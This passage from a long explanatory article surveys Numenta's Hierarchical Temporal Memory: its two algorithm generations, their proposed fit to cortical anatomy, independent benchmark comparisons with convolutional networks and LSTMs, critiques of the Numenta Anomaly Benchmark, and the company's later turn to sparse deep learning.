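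A higher node also sends messages down, giving each node below it a probability for each of that node's chains. The lower node repeats the calculation with this probability as an extra factor to get its belief in each coincidence, then works out messages for the nodes below it. This is a version of belief propagation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. It gives precise meanings to two vague terms in *On Intelligence*. The "name" of a sequence becomes the score of a Markov chain, and a prediction from above becomes a set of probabilities.

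In the 2009 equations, however, the downward messages did not change the upward ones. They could help show which edges in a picture belonged to the recognised object, but they couldn't correct the network's first guess. Maltoni reports that most practical results with HTM used the upward flow alone. The software people tested was therefore mostly a classifier of still images that had learned from moving ones, and it left out most of the prediction that Hawkins considered the basis of intelligence.

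Numenta did try a few moving inputs. In one small experiment, the network identified drawings as they moved across a noisy background. Using the order of the frames made it up to 30% more accurate than averaging its answers over four frames. But the chains advanced one step at each clock tick, so they could recognise a sequence only at the speed they had learned it. George and Hawkins outlined ways round this but left the details for later.

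### Fitting the equations to the cortex

George and Hawkins also proposed that the cortex carries out these equations, with each layer doing a different part of the calculation.

| Cortical layer | Proposed job |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries feedback from higher areas and signals about timing |
| 2 and 3 | Store the Markov chains and send their scores to higher areas |
| 4 | Compares the input with stored coincidences |
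| 5 | Calculates the belief in each coincidence |
| 6 | Works out the messages for lower areas |

George and Hawkins started with equations that combined Hawkins's theory with Pearl's mathematics. Other researchers had already suggested that the visual cortex might use belief propagation. George and Hawkins drew their equations as a circuit of idealised neurons, then arranged the neurons in layers and columns until the circuit "matched most of the prominent features found in mammalian neocortex". They used biology to help decide where each calculation should go, but they did not derive the calculations from the anatomy.

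Parts of the match are quite good. Layer 4 gets little feedback, which suits a layer that only compares input with stored patterns. It sends most of its output to layers 2 and 3, where long sideways connections could link the steps of a sequence. George and Hawkins also cite recordings in which the response of cells in these layers to vertical and sideways input together exceeded the sum of their responses to each alone. This is roughly what a neuron would need to do to multiply, as the equation for α requires.

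Other parts are closer to guesswork. For timing, George and Hawkins chose a loop through a part of the thalamus because its connections were in the right places. They admitted that nothing else supported the choice and that they had found no evidence of anyone ever recording from those cells. They relied partly on introspection about listening to music when they proposed that one type of layer 5 cell anticipates events. The model has no inhibitory cells. Where layer 4 is faint, they allowed layer 3 to take over its function.

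This flexibility makes the mapping hard to test as a whole, although it contains some specific predictions. For example, layers 2 and 3 should contain two classes of cell, only one of which receives feedback from higher areas through layer 1. George and Hawkins had no data for or against this. They showed that a cortex-like circuit could carry out their equations, which is much weaker than showing that the cortex does. Numenta also presented its next algorithm, which was very different, as a model of cortical layers, so the known anatomy was evidently compatible with very different algorithms.

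### How well it recognised images

Numenta's main test, called Pictures, used simple line drawings in 48 categories. The test images were shifted, stretched, distorted and covered in noise. A program that just looked for the most similar stored example got 35% right. An early network that used temporal groups only at the bottom level got 49%. Adding them at higher levels raised this to 72%, which is good evidence that grouping by time helped.

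George and Hawkins also tried photographs from Caltech-101, a standard test with 101 object categories. They replaced the learned patterns at the bottom level with hand-designed edge detectors, and the network then got 50% right with 15 training images per category and 62% with 30. They said they had not tried to optimise the system and only wanted to check that it was within the range of published results.

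The best independent evidence comes from Davide Maltoni, a computer scientist at the University of Bologna with no business ties to Numenta. He wrote his own version of the first HTM, improved how it formed groups, and compared it with other methods. The most important of these was LeNet5, a convolutional network from 1998. Convolutional networks are a type of deep learning in which the same small feature detectors scan the whole image and backpropagation adjusts all the weights. Maltoni used three sets of small images: printed digits he had rotated and resized, Numenta's line drawings, and handwritten digits from USPS, a well-known public benchmark.

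| Test | Training images | First HTM | LeNet5 | Most similar example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed digits | 250 | 94.6% | 89.2% | 86.5% |
| Line drawings, 8 categories | 100 | 84.2% | 55.3% | 33.7% |
| Line drawings, 48 categories | 453 | 71.1% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 84.1% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 93.4% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 7,291 | 95.6% | 96.4% | 94.4% |

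These are respectable results, and Maltoni was careful not to favour HTM. On the first two kinds of image, he trained the other methods on the same shifted copies that HTM's top node had received. He also stopped LeNet5's training when it did best on the test images, which gave LeNet5 an advantage. HTM learned the full set of line drawings in under two minutes, compared with 77 minutes for LeNet5.

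The huge lead on the line drawings still calls for some caution. Numenta designed the test, and the black-and-white images suited HTM especially well because they contained fewer than 200 different small patches. LeNet5 was a small network built for characters, and it got only 89% of even its training images right. A larger or better-adapted convolutional network might have done much better.

The handwritten digits are the fairest test because neither Numenta nor Maltoni designed them. HTM had a small lead with 100 training images but lost it as the number grew. Maltoni regained the lead by giving neighbouring nodes overlapping patches, which raised the score on the full set to 97.1%. That is about 14 more correct digits than LeNet5 out of 2,007, and training took nearly six hours instead of 37 minutes. At this scale the first HTM was competitive with an established method, though far from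 the general machine vision Hawkins had promised.

### Why Numenta started again

The first HTM did not scale well. When Maltoni trained it on 1,000 handwritten digits, the top node stored 4,316 separate coincidences. With all 7,291 digits, shown in 39,368 slightly shifted versions, it stored 30,936. The network was close to memorising every example, whereas LeNet5 had about 51,000 weights however many images it learned from. Larger colour photographs would have made this much worse because they vary far more than small digits.

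Maltoni traced the problem to the way the higher nodes encoded patterns. Forty on-off units can represent only 40 patterns if each unit stands for one pattern, but about a trillion if each combination of active units stands for a different one. Numenta's own versions partly used such combinations, storing a random selection of coincidences and allowing several to be active at once. But George and Hawkins had no good rule for deciding how many to store.

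It was also hard to teach a trained network anything new. Higher nodes stored their patterns as lists of lower-level groups, so changing those groups would invalidate everything above them. Maltoni suggested keeping the groups fixed and adjusting the probabilities with backpropagation, which would have moved the first HTM towards deep learning. He said his preliminary experiments were interesting.

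In December 2010, Numenta instead published new learning algorithms, the basis of the second HTM, which represents each input as a combination of a few active cells among many. Maltoni presented the change as a response to the scaling problem. The first HTM's rigid treatment of time was probably another reason, since Hawkins's theory was largely about sequences.

George left in 2010 and co-founded Vicarious, which worked on vision. An outside observer on an internet forum described a rift in which Hawkins wanted to concentrate on learning over time and George wanted to get vision right first, but he warned that he might be badly wrong because the company was secretive. His account fits what the two men built next, but anyone who already knew about those projects could have guessed at the disagreement from them alone.

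## How Numenta's second system learned sequences

Numenta kept the name HTM for its second system but replaced almost everything else. The second HTM is a single sheet of simulated cells that learns which inputs tend to follow which. It has no tree of nodes or Bayesian probabilities, and it learns as the data arrive, with no separate training phase. Data pass through four stages. An encoder turns each reading into a list of bits. The spatial pooler converts that list into a code of a fixed form, the temporal memory learns the order in which codes appear and predicts the next one, and a classifier translates the prediction back into a number or a label. Numenta's researchers described the details in papers from 2015 to 2017.

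### Sparse distributed representations

All the codes inside the system are sparse distributed representations (SDRs), which are long lists of bits with only about 2% on. A typical SDR has 2,048 bits, of which 40 are on. The information is in which bits are on, and there are 2.37 × 10⁸⁴ ways to choose 40 bits from 2,048.

The similarity of two SDRs is their overlap, the number of on bits they share. The encoder has to give similar inputs overlapping SDRs. For a number, it switches on a block of neighbouring bits whose position depends on the value, so nearby numbers share bits and distant ones don't. Numenta's engineers wrote separate encoders for different types of data. *A Two-Layer Self-Organizing Map with Vector Symbolic Architecture* points out that producing such codes can be difficult when the data change often.

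Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, worked out how reliable these codes are. The program treats two SDRs as a match if their overlap reaches a threshold θ. With 40 bits on and a threshold of 20, noise can move half the on bits and the match still holds. The risk is that an unrelated SDR will match by accident. If both SDRs have n bits with w of them on, in random positions, the probability of an accidental match is

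P(overlap ≥ θ) = Σ C(w, b) · C(n − w, w − b) / C(n, w), summed from b = θ to b = w.

C(n, w) is the number of ways to choose w things from n. The first factor counts the ways to pick b of the first SDR's on bits, the second counts the ways to pick the rest from its off bits, and the denominator counts all possible SDRs.

For n = 2,048, w = 40 and θ = 20, the first term of the sum has the factors C(40, 20) ≈ 1.38 × 10¹¹ and C(2008, 20) ≈ 4.25 × 10⁴⁷. Their product, divided by 2.37 × 10⁸⁴, is about 2.47 × 10⁻²⁶. The next term is 1% as large and the rest are negligible, so the total is about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶. Two random SDRs of this size share fewer than one active bit on average, so sharing 20 is very unlikely. False matches are much more likely with small codes. With 64 bits, 4 of them active, and a threshold of 2, the chance is 1.7%.

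The program can also merge several SDRs by switching on every bit that is on in any of them. Merging 20 turns on about a third of the 2,048 bits, and the chance that all of a random SDR's on bits fall within that third is on the order of 10⁻²⁰. This lets the system hold many predictions at once without confusing them.

The formulas assume random patterns, but encoders are designed to make related inputs overlap. The system is therefore far more likely to confuse two similar readings than the formulas predict.

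### The spatial pooler

The encoder's output can have any proportion of its bits on. The spatial pooler turns it into an SDR with 2% of its bits on, in which each bit stands for a minicolumn, a group of cells that all respond to the same input. In the brain, minicolumns are 20 to 60 micrometres across, much narrower than the columns Mountcastle inferred from his electrode recordings. *The HTM Spatial Pooler* (Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins, 2017) gives the pooler's full procedure.

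Each minicolumn has a set of potential connections to the input bits, and each connection has a permanence, a number from 0 to 1 that represents how far a synapse has grown. The connection works fully at 0.5 or above and not at all below that. Permanences start at random, so about half the potential connections work from the beginning. When an input arrives, each minicolumn counts how many of its working connections lead to bits that are on, and the 2% of minicolumns with the highest counts become active. Each active minicolumn then raises the permanence of its connections to on bits by 0.1 and lowers the others by 0.02. This makes the same minicolumns more likely to become active when a similar input appears, even if some of its bits are wrong.

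With competition alone, some minicolumns would never win and so never learn. Numenta's remedy is boosting, which multiplies each minicolumn's count by a factor that depends on how often it has won recently:

bᵢ = exp(−β(āᵢ − ā)).

Here āᵢ is how often minicolumn i has won in roughly the last 1,000 inputs, ā is the average for its neighbours, and β is 100. If the neighbours win 2% of the time on average, a minicolumn's count is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, if it never wins, and by about 0.14 if it wins 4% of the time.

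Boosting seems essential, since in one of Numenta's own tests a pooler that learned without it did only about as well as one with fixed random connections. But boosting can also interfere with continuous learning, which was the system's main attraction. When the inputs change completely, boosting recruits all the minicolumns to represent the new ones, and Cui and his co-authors acknowledge that the pooler then forgets the old ones.

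### The temporal memory

The spatial pooler gives an input roughly the same SDR whatever came before it. The temporal memory adds that context by putting several cells in each minicolumn, usually 32, which makes 65,536 cells in all. *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (Hawkins and Ahmad, 2016) and *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) describe nearly the same algorithm.

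Input from the spatial pooler can make a cell fire. The cell also receives signals from other cells in the sheet on its dendritic segments, which represent short stretches of the branches where a real neuron receives signals. Each segment has its own synapses, with permanences like those in the spatial pooler. If more than about 15 working synapses on a single segment come from active cells, the cell enters a predictive state. It doesn't fire, but it will have priority if its minicolumn wins at the next step. A cell can have 128 segments, so it can learn to enter the predictive state in many different situations.

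At each time step, the program does the following:

1. It takes the 40 winning minicolumns from the spatial pooler.
2. In each winning minicolumn, it activates only the cells that were in the predictive state. If there were none, it activates all 32, which is known as bursting.
3. It updates the synapses.
4. It compares every segment with the cells that are now active, and puts cells into the predictive state for the next step.

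An input the system predicted exactly activates about 40 cells, while a completely unexpected one activates 1,280. Numenta used this kind of mismatch between prediction and input to detect anomalies in data.

### How C comes to predict D or Y

Suppose the data contain two sequences, ABCD and XBCY. The right prediction after C depends on the first letter, two steps earlier. A system that remembered only the current letter would have to predict both D and Y after C.

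Each letter always activates its own set of 40 minicolumns. After learning, which cells fire inside them depends on the context. B′ stands for the 40 cells, one in each of B's minicolumns, that fire when B follows A, and B″ for the 40 that fire when B follows X. C′ and C″ are the corresponding cells for C.

When A arrives unpredicted, its minicolumns burst. The B′ cells have segments with synapses from A's cells, so they enter the predictive state, and when B arrives, only B′ fires. The C′ cells have segments that respond to B′, so they enter the predictive state next, and when C arrives, only C′ fires. The cells for D have segments that respond to C′, so the system predicts D. If the sequence had begun with X, B″ and C″ would have fired instead, and the system would have predicted Y. C activates the same minicolumns in both sequences, but different cells within them.

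| Input so far | Active cells for the last letter | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | All (burst) | B′ |
| A, B | B′ | C′ |
| A, B, C | C′ | D |
| X, B, C | C″ | Y |
| B, C, with no first letter | C′ and C″ | D and Y |

In the last row, B arrives unexpectedly and bursts, so B′ and B″ are both active. They put C′ and C″ into the predictive state, and both of those fire when C arrives. The system then predicts both endings until the next letter shows which is correct.

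With 32 cells in each of 40 minicolumns, there are 32⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, ways to represent one letter in different contexts, but the network has far too few synapses to use them all. Hawkins and Ahmad estimate that it can store about 320,000 transitions if every cell can recognise 200 patterns and each transition uses 40 cells. It stores only these transitions, with no record of where a sequence begins or how long it is. It also ignores exact timing, so it can predict that C follows B but not how long C should take to arrive.

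### The learning rule

The temporal memory learns by a Hebbian rule. If a cell was in the predictive state and then fired, the program reinforces the segment that made the prediction. For each synapse on that segment, the permanence D changes by

ΔD = p⁺ · a − p⁻ · (1 − a),

where a is 1 if the cell sending the signal was active at the previous step and 0 if it wasn't. Cui and colleagues set both p⁺ and p⁻ to 0.1.

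If a minicolumn bursts, no segment made a correct prediction, so the program reinforces the one that came closest. If none came close, it creates a new segment on one of the least-used cells, with synapses from a sample of the cells that were active at the previous step. The first time B follows X, no existing segment resembles X's activity, so the program creates new segments on little-used cells, which makes B″ separate from B′. New synapses start at a permanence of 0.21 and need 0.5 to work, so a segment created after a single odd event doesn't affect predictions until the program has reinforced it three times.

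When a segment's prediction is wrong, each of its synapses loses only 0.01. The penalty has to be small because whenever the system correctly predicts two possible endings, one of them will not appear. With these values, a synapse tends to weaken if the event it predicts follows less than about one time in eleven.

Context spreads gradually along a sequence. While B still bursts, its activity is the same after A as after X, so the two cases can't be distinguished at C. C can split into C′ and C″ only once B has split. This fits Cui and colleagues' finding that the number of examples the system needed rose in proportion to how far back the relevant context was.

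### The biological case

Hawkins and Ahmad argue that the simple units of most artificial neural networks leave out an important feature of pyramidal neurons, the most common excitatory cells in the cortex. These neurons have thousands of synapses, most of them so far from the cell body that a single one has little effect there. But experimenters have found that when 8 to 20 synapses close together on a dendrite become active at once, they trigger a local electrical event called an NMDA spike. This spike raises the voltage of the cell body, but usually not enough to make the cell fire.

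Hawkins and Ahmad then calculate how well a dendrite could recognise a pattern from so few synapses. In their example, 2,000 of 200,000 cells are active, and a segment has synapses from 10 of them and spikes only if all 10 are active. The chance that a random pattern would set it off is 9.8 × 10⁻²¹. If the segment has 20 synapses and still needs only 10, it tolerates 50% noise, and their formula gives a chance of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. (The paper prints 10⁻¹⁸, apparently a slip.) A neuron with 6,000 synapses, using 20 for each pattern, could recognise about 300 patterns. The calculations are sound, but they assume random activity and synapses grouped in the right places.

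Hawkins and Ahmad hypothesise that the raised voltage from an NMDA spike is a prediction, and that a cell in this state fires slightly earlier than its neighbours and silences them through fast inhibition. In their account, the basal dendrites, near the bottom of the cell, would learn transitions, while the apical dendrites, which extend towards the surface of the cortex, would receive feedback that predicts a whole sequence at once. They also suggest that every layer of the cortex does some version of this. Recordings show that activity becomes sparser when sensory input is predictable, as the theory requires, but other theories could explain that too.

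A more distinctive prediction is that an unexpected input should activate many cells in the same minicolumn, all with the same preferences. In experiments on surprise, Furutachi, Franklin and colleagues recorded amplified responses that fit this bursting better than they fit the separate surprise cells of *On Intelligence*, but Westerberg and colleagues' preprint is evidence against bursting in early visual areas.

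The minicolumns are probably the weakest part of the biological case. Their cells must become active together while learning a shared preference for an input, but suppress one another when one of them has made a correct prediction. Hawkins and Ahmad didn't propose a specific way for the cortex to do both. The 2017 paper on the spatial pooler sketched two circuits that might give the cells a shared preference, but acknowledged that the usefulness of minicolumns was still controversial. Hawkins and Ahmad note that any small group of mutually inhibiting cells with the same preferences could replace a minicolumn, which makes the theory easier to defend but harder to test. The speed of learning is another difficulty. They say that the hippocampus learns too fast to rely on growing new synapses, which can take hours in an adult. The same objection seems to apply to anything the cortex learns within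 minutes.

HTM's design was supposed to be biologically realistic. *HTMRL* (2020), which applies HTM to learning from rewards, describes a strict rule that the model may include only what the neocortex could plausibly do. But *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons* says that HTM's learning mechanisms can only partly be related to known biology. The version in that paper replaces HTM's fixed time steps with neurons that fire in continuous time, and it still learns sequences that depend on context. This makes it more plausible that real neurons could work this way, but doesn't show that they do.

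The theory also does not show that a machine needs dendrites. Earlier researchers had suggested that a neuron with active dendrites is equivalent to a small network of ordinary artificial units. Hawkins and Ahmad concede that such units could conceivably do everything their neuron does, but argue that their version is more elegant and closer to the biology.

### What the design leaves out

By design, the second HTM has no global measure of error. Hawkins and Ahmad required every learning rule to use only information available at the neuron itself, "without the need for a global objective function". The temporal memory does react to failed predictions, because bursting triggers learning. But without a measure of overall performance, learning can't favor the changes that would improve it most. The system will store a transition between two meaningless readings as readily as one that matters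 to the user. The classifier does learn from the difference between its predictions and the actual outcomes, but that error never changes the cells the classifier reads.

The system therefore has no credit assignment across its stages. Suppose a small difference between two readings determines whether D or Y comes next. If the spatial pooler gives both readings the same minicolumns, and nothing earlier in the sequence tells them apart, the temporal memory will keep predicting both D and Y. In a deep network, backpropagation would push the early layers to separate the readings to reduce the error. Here the failed predictions never reach the spatial pooler, so a person may have to notice the problem and redesign the encoder. This also limits generalisation. Hawkins and Ahmad say that the system can make new predictions by analogy, because similar inputs have overlapping SDRs, but the encoder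 largely fixes in advance which inputs count as similar.

The system also lacks credit assignment across time. Its learning rule uses only the previous step, so A affects the prediction of D only because B′ and C′ pass the context along. If a random symbol replaces B, that context is lost. C bursts, and the system predicts both D and Y even though A came earlier. To avoid this, some cells would have to learn to retain A and ignore the symbols that follow, but no rule rewards a cell for being useful three steps later. A long short-term memory network, a type of deep-learning system with trainable gates that control what it remembers, can learn to do this through backpropagation.

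Although it is called hierarchical temporal memory, the system in these papers also has no working hierarchy. Cui and colleagues model a single region and leave out feedback. Hawkins and Ahmad explain how feedback to the apical dendrites might work, but omit those dendrites from their simulation. Without a higher region, the system has nothing like the steady "name" for a sequence that was central to *On Intelligence*. It can follow a melody note by note, but it can't represent the whole melody as one part of a larger pattern.

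Cui and colleagues suggested that higher regions working on longer timescales could restore the context after an interruption. They also wrote that they did not yet know whether HTM could handle speech or video. A hierarchy might help with both, but it would make the lack of credit assignment a more serious problem, because each level would have to learn codes useful to the levels above it without receiving any error signal from them.

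## How Numenta's second system performed

Numenta's main test of the second HTM is in the sequence-learning paper by Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins, who compared it with several established methods, first on artificial sequences and then on New York taxi data. The most important of these was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), then the leading deep-learning method for sequences. Cui and colleagues claimed only that HTM matched the LSTM's accuracy, but said it did so while learning continuously, adapting faster when the data changed and needing no adjustment from one task to the next.

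### Artificial sequences

The artificial data came from eight sequences of symbols that overlapped like ABCD and XBCY, so the last symbol depended on how the sequence began. Cui and colleagues presented the sequences in random order and put a random symbol, drawn from a set of 50,000, after each one. Nothing marked where a sequence began. They scored only the predictions of each sequence's last symbol.

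HTM soon predicted every ending correctly while going through the data only once. An LSTM also reached a perfect score, but only when Cui and colleagues retrained it every 1,000 symbols on the most recent 9,000, which meant going over the same data many times. Another LSTM, which adjusted its weights after every symbol, did best at the start but never reached a perfect score. After 10,000 symbols, the researchers swapped the endings of pairs of sequences. HTM and the continuously updated LSTM recovered quickly. The retrained LSTM took much longer because its stored data still contained the old endings.

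HTM did especially well when each sequence had four possible endings. It learned to predict all four, while the LSTM could handle only two. The LSTM's failure seems to have had more to do with its output format than with its memory. Cui and colleagues had represented each symbol as a list of 25 random numbers, and the LSTM had to output a single list of this kind. If four endings are equally likely, the best single output is roughly the average of their lists, which may not resemble any of them. A network that gives a separate probability for every symbol, as language models do, doesn't have this problem. Cui and colleagues knew this but considered such a network unsuitable when the number of symbols is very large or unknown in advance.

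The LSTM also had only 20 memory units, whereas HTM had 65,536 cells, so the comparison is weak evidence of what LSTMs could do.

Cui and colleagues also reported tests on which HTM did less well. When they replaced one symbol near the start of each sequence with a random one, HTM's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing between two endings. The LSTM did slightly better if the substitutions were present throughout training, but worse if they began only after it had learned the clean sequences. On the Reber grammar, a standard test in which a small set of rules generates strings of letters, the LSTM got 100% right after 500 strings and HTM got 98.4%. Cui and colleagues thought HTM was approximating the grammar by memorising examples, which would take more training as the strings became longer and more varied.

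The journal version, *Continuous online sequence learning* (2016), adds that LSTMs can solve the parity problem and HTM cannot. The problem is to decide whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A system can solve it for strings of any length by remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even, and switching at every 1. HTM stores particular transitions in particular contexts, and has no way to discover that many different histories have the same parity. For a system meant to lead to general intelligence, this is a more serious limitation than a slightly lower score on a grammar test.

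HTM was very resistant to damage. Cui and colleagues could delete 30% of its cells without affecting its predictions, while the LSTM's accuracy dropped quickly after much smaller losses. They acknowledged that a different training method, such as dropout, might have made the LSTM more resistant. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

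### Taxi demand in New York

For a more realistic test, Cui and colleagues used counts of taxi passengers in New York in each half hour. Every system had to predict the count two and a half hours ahead. HTM and the LSTM received the current count, the time of day and the day of the week. The other methods included ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method, and two kinds of neural network in which most of the connections are random and fixed.

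HTM and the LSTM were about equally accurate, and both had much lower errors than ARIMA and the two random networks. Cui and colleagues had tuned the LSTM by hand for this task, while HTM kept the settings it had used on the artificial sequences. They then lowered weekday morning traffic by 20% and raised weekday night traffic by 20% in the data from 1 April 2015 onwards. Both systems immediately became less accurate. HTM's error came back down in about two weeks, but the LSTM's stayed high for much longer.

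How they trained the LSTM explains much of this difference. They retrained it every week on its most recent 1,000, 3,000 or 6,000 readings. At 336 readings a week, the largest of these sets covers nearly 18 weeks, so for months after the change, most of its training data would have come from before it. Training on fewer readings would have let the LSTM adapt sooner but given it less to learn from. HTM avoided this tradeoff by updating its connections with every reading, which is a practical advantage when conditions change often.

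### An independent comparison

*Hierarchical Temporal Memory and Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction* (Struye and Latré, 2020) reports that for several years this was the only published comparison of HTM with other methods on forecasting. Outsiders paid HTM little attention for a few reasons. *A Mathematical Formalization of Hierarchical Temporal Memory's Spatial Pooler* (2016) mentions that Numenta kept changing the algorithm and had not given it a formal mathematical model. In a blog summary of the work of Cui and colleagues, Adrian Colyer noted that HTM research tended to appear outside the usual machine-learning conferences and so may have received less scrutiny.

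Jakob Struye and Steven Latré, of the University of Antwerp, repeated the taxi experiment using Numenta's published code. They found mistakes that had helped both systems. HTM's classifier had learned from passenger counts that should not yet have been available, and the LSTM's inputs had been scaled using an average that included future data. Correcting these mistakes made little difference to the results.

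A third mistake had made the LSTM's predictions considerably worse. After each weekly retraining, it started with an empty memory, so its first forecasts were close to the overall average whatever the time of day. Struye and Latré fixed this by running the earlier data through it before generating new predictions. They also stopped wiping its weights before each retraining, trained it to minimise the same kind of error the test measured, and retrained it less often. These simple changes reduced its error by about a quarter.

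They then searched through thousands of combinations of settings. The best version received the last 75 readings, about a day and a half of data, at once and had no memory between predictions.

The table compares each system with a simple rule that predicts the same passenger count as 24 hours earlier. An error of 0.5 means the system was half as far off as this rule. The last column gives the error as a percentage of the average passenger count.

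| System | Error relative to the simple rule | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| HTM, Numenta's result | 0.455 | 8.1% |
| LSTM, Numenta's result | 0.461 | 8.2% |
| HTM, with the mistake corrected | 0.460 | 8.2% |
| HTM, with the temporal memory removed | 0.417 | 7.4% |
| LSTM, after the simple changes | 0.359 | 6.4% |
| LSTM, best version | 0.304 | 5.4% |

Struye and Latré reported that the best LSTM beat the best HTM by 32.2%. That figure includes some of the data they had used to choose the LSTM's settings, which gave the LSTM an unfair advantage. On the later data used for the table, the LSTM still led by about 27%, which contradicts Numenta's finding that the two systems were equally accurate. Struye and Latré also tried tuning HTM, but this did not improve it.

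The best LSTM took 483 seconds to run, compared with 276 for HTM. But a smaller LSTM took 50 seconds and was nearly as accurate as the best one, so HTM had no advantage in speed either.

The most damaging result for HTM came from an ablation experiment in which Struye and Latré removed the temporal memory, the part that learns sequences. Without it, HTM became more accurate and ran almost four times faster. The remaining system consisted of an encoder, the spatial pooler and a simple classifier. It could learn how many passengers to expect given the current count on, say, a Tuesday evening, but it had no record of earlier readings. Numenta had presented the taxi test as evidence for a theory of how the cortex learns sequences, yet the component based on that theory made the predictions worse.

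Removing the spatial pooler as well made the results much worse, so the spatial pooler was helping. Training the temporal memory in advance, along with the spatial pooler, lowered the full system's error to 0.439, which was still higher than the error without temporal memory.

Struye and Latré concluded that the parts of HTM and the LSTM designed to handle time contributed nothing on this task. Their best LSTM didn't use its memory, and they built simpler networks with no memory that did as well or better. The taxi data was therefore a poor test of remembering sequences, the ability Numenta most wanted to demonstrate, and the results don't show that LSTMs are better at it than HTM.

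Another of their experiments put HTM at an unfair disadvantage. They removed the day and time from the input, leaving only the passenger count. HTM's error rose to nearly twice that of the simple rule, while the LSTM's rose only slightly. But they had used the version of HTM without temporal memory, so it had to predict demand from a single count. The same count can occur in the morning, when demand is rising, and late at night, when it is falling. The LSTM received 75 readings, so it could distinguish the two cases.

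The comparison also weakens Numenta's claims about convenience. HTM was supposed to learn in one pass, but the code first ran the initial 5,000 readings through the spatial pooler five times. It was also supposed to need no tuning, yet Struye and Latré assumed that somebody had adjusted the encoders by hand. They did not test the sudden change in traffic, so Numenta's result on adaptation still stands. HTM may have been a reasonable choice for data that change without warning, but it was not competitive on accuracy once outsiders had set up the alternative properly.

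### The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark

Numenta also applied HTM to detecting anomalies. This task suited HTM better than forecasting did, because its bursts of activity already mark unexpected inputs and it can adapt as normal behaviour changes. To compare anomaly-detection methods, the company released the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, a collection of real and artificial data with the unusual periods labelled.

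The benchmark gives more credit for detecting a problem early. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh (2020) illustrate the practical reason in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, with a pump that weakens over ten days and spoils a batch of product each day. A program that detects the problem on the first day saves ten batches, and one that detects it on the last day saves only one. A scoring method that counted both as one correct detection would miss most of this difference. Wu and Keogh nevertheless found Numenta's scores extremely difficult to interpret, and said hardly anyone used the scoring method.

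They had more serious objections to the data. They called an example trivial if they could find the anomaly with one line of code using only basic operations, such as averages and differences between neighbouring readings. Most of Numenta's examples were trivial by this standard. In one artificial example, the anomaly is that spikes become more frequent, which a short calculation can detect.

Wu and Keogh admitted that such a line of code is easier to write after seeing the answer, and a person has to choose the thresholds. They counted the trivial cases systematically only in a different benchmark, Yahoo's, where they solved 316 of 367 examples. For Numenta's collection, they gave examples and a general judgement. But their argument does not require the single line of code to be a good detector, because a complicated method's success is not very informative if such a simple method can also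 succeed.

Some of the labels were also questionable. Numenta's benchmark includes New York taxi demand from July 2014 to January 2015, with five official anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh point out that the anomaly attributed to the marathon was caused by the clocks changing on the same day. They found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, including Independence Day, Labor Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict police officers over the death of Eric Garner. A program that detected those events would lose points for false alarms. The benchmark could therefore score HTM or any of its competitors too low as easily as too high.

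Numenta designed the benchmark while developing its own detector, so a good score for HTM would be weaker evidence than a good score on someone else's test. Wu and Keogh recommended that researchers abandon the benchmark, along with those from Yahoo, NASA and another group. They did not single out HTM. They also found no convincing evidence that deep learning detected anomalies better than much simpler methods, so in 2020 it had no clear advantage in this field. Struye and Latré criticized HTM as a forecaster but described it as a competent tool for anomaly detection.

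Researchers still disagree about what a good benchmark would look like. Wu and Keogh wanted exactly one anomaly in each test series, so that a program would only have to locate it and anyone could understand the score. *PaAno* (2026), a paper presenting a newer detection method, treats that restriction as unrealistic. It uses TSB-AD, a benchmark from 2024 with corrected labels and a more realistic distribution of anomalies. It is unclear how HTM would do against current methods, because recent comparisons that include it are hard to find and the data behind its early results had problems.

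### Grok and the move to deep learning

Numenta's main product based on this work was Grok, which monitored computer systems for unusual behaviour. A separate company, Grokstream, still uses the name. Grokstream's *A Machine Learning Guide to HTM* says HTM shows promise for combining with recurrent neural networks, the family that includes LSTMs. That is a modest recommendation from a company with an interest in the technology. Grok doesn't seem to have made Numenta much of a commercial business. In August 2023, 18 years after its founding, Numenta still said it was about to bring its "first commercial products to market".

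By then Numenta had largely stopped asking customers to replace deep learning with HTM and was trying to reduce the computation deep learning needs by borrowing the idea of sparsity. In an ordinary neural network, most of the weights and many of the units' outputs are not zero, and the computer has to multiply each output by the weights on its connections. If only 10% of the weights and 10% of the outputs are non-zero, and their positions are unrelated, only about 1% of the multiplications can affect the result, so in principle the computer could skip the other 99%.

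In practice this is difficult because processors are fastest when they work through regular blocks of numbers. Finding the scattered non-zero values can take longer than multiplying everything. Numenta's patents, listed in IPQwery's *Numenta, Inc*, describe several ways round this. One is to pack several sparse sets of weights into a single full one. Suppose four sets each have non-zero weights in a quarter of their positions, and no two sets use the same position. The computer can merge them into one full set and multiply it by the inputs once. It then sorts the products by set and adds up each group, which gives the same four answers with a quarter of the multiplications.

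Some of these designs also keep only the strongest outputs of a layer and set the rest to zero, much as HTM's spatial pooler does. But the networks learn very differently from HTM. One of the patent applications describes training a network by backpropagation and then removing weights that contribute little. Another describes starting with an ordinary network and alternating between removing weights and retraining the rest. Hawkins and Ahmad had required HTM to learn without a global measure of error, and Numenta gave up that requirement when it moved to deep learning.

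Numenta's researchers also tried to use their ideas about dendrites to help deep networks learn several tasks in succession. An ordinary network tends to lose what it learned on earlier tasks, because training on a new task changes the same weights. In Numenta's version, each unit has extra segments that respond to a signal about the current task and make the unit more or less likely to be active. Different tasks then use partly different units, so learning one disrupts the others less. Context plays a similar role in HTM, but here backpropagation trains the connections.

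So the cortical ideas about which parts of a network should be active carried over to deep learning, but HTM's method of learning did not. Even the success of sparsity would be little evidence for Numenta's theory of the brain, because deep-learning researchers had been removing unnecessary weights from networks since around 1990 simply to save memory and computation.

### Language models on ordinary processors

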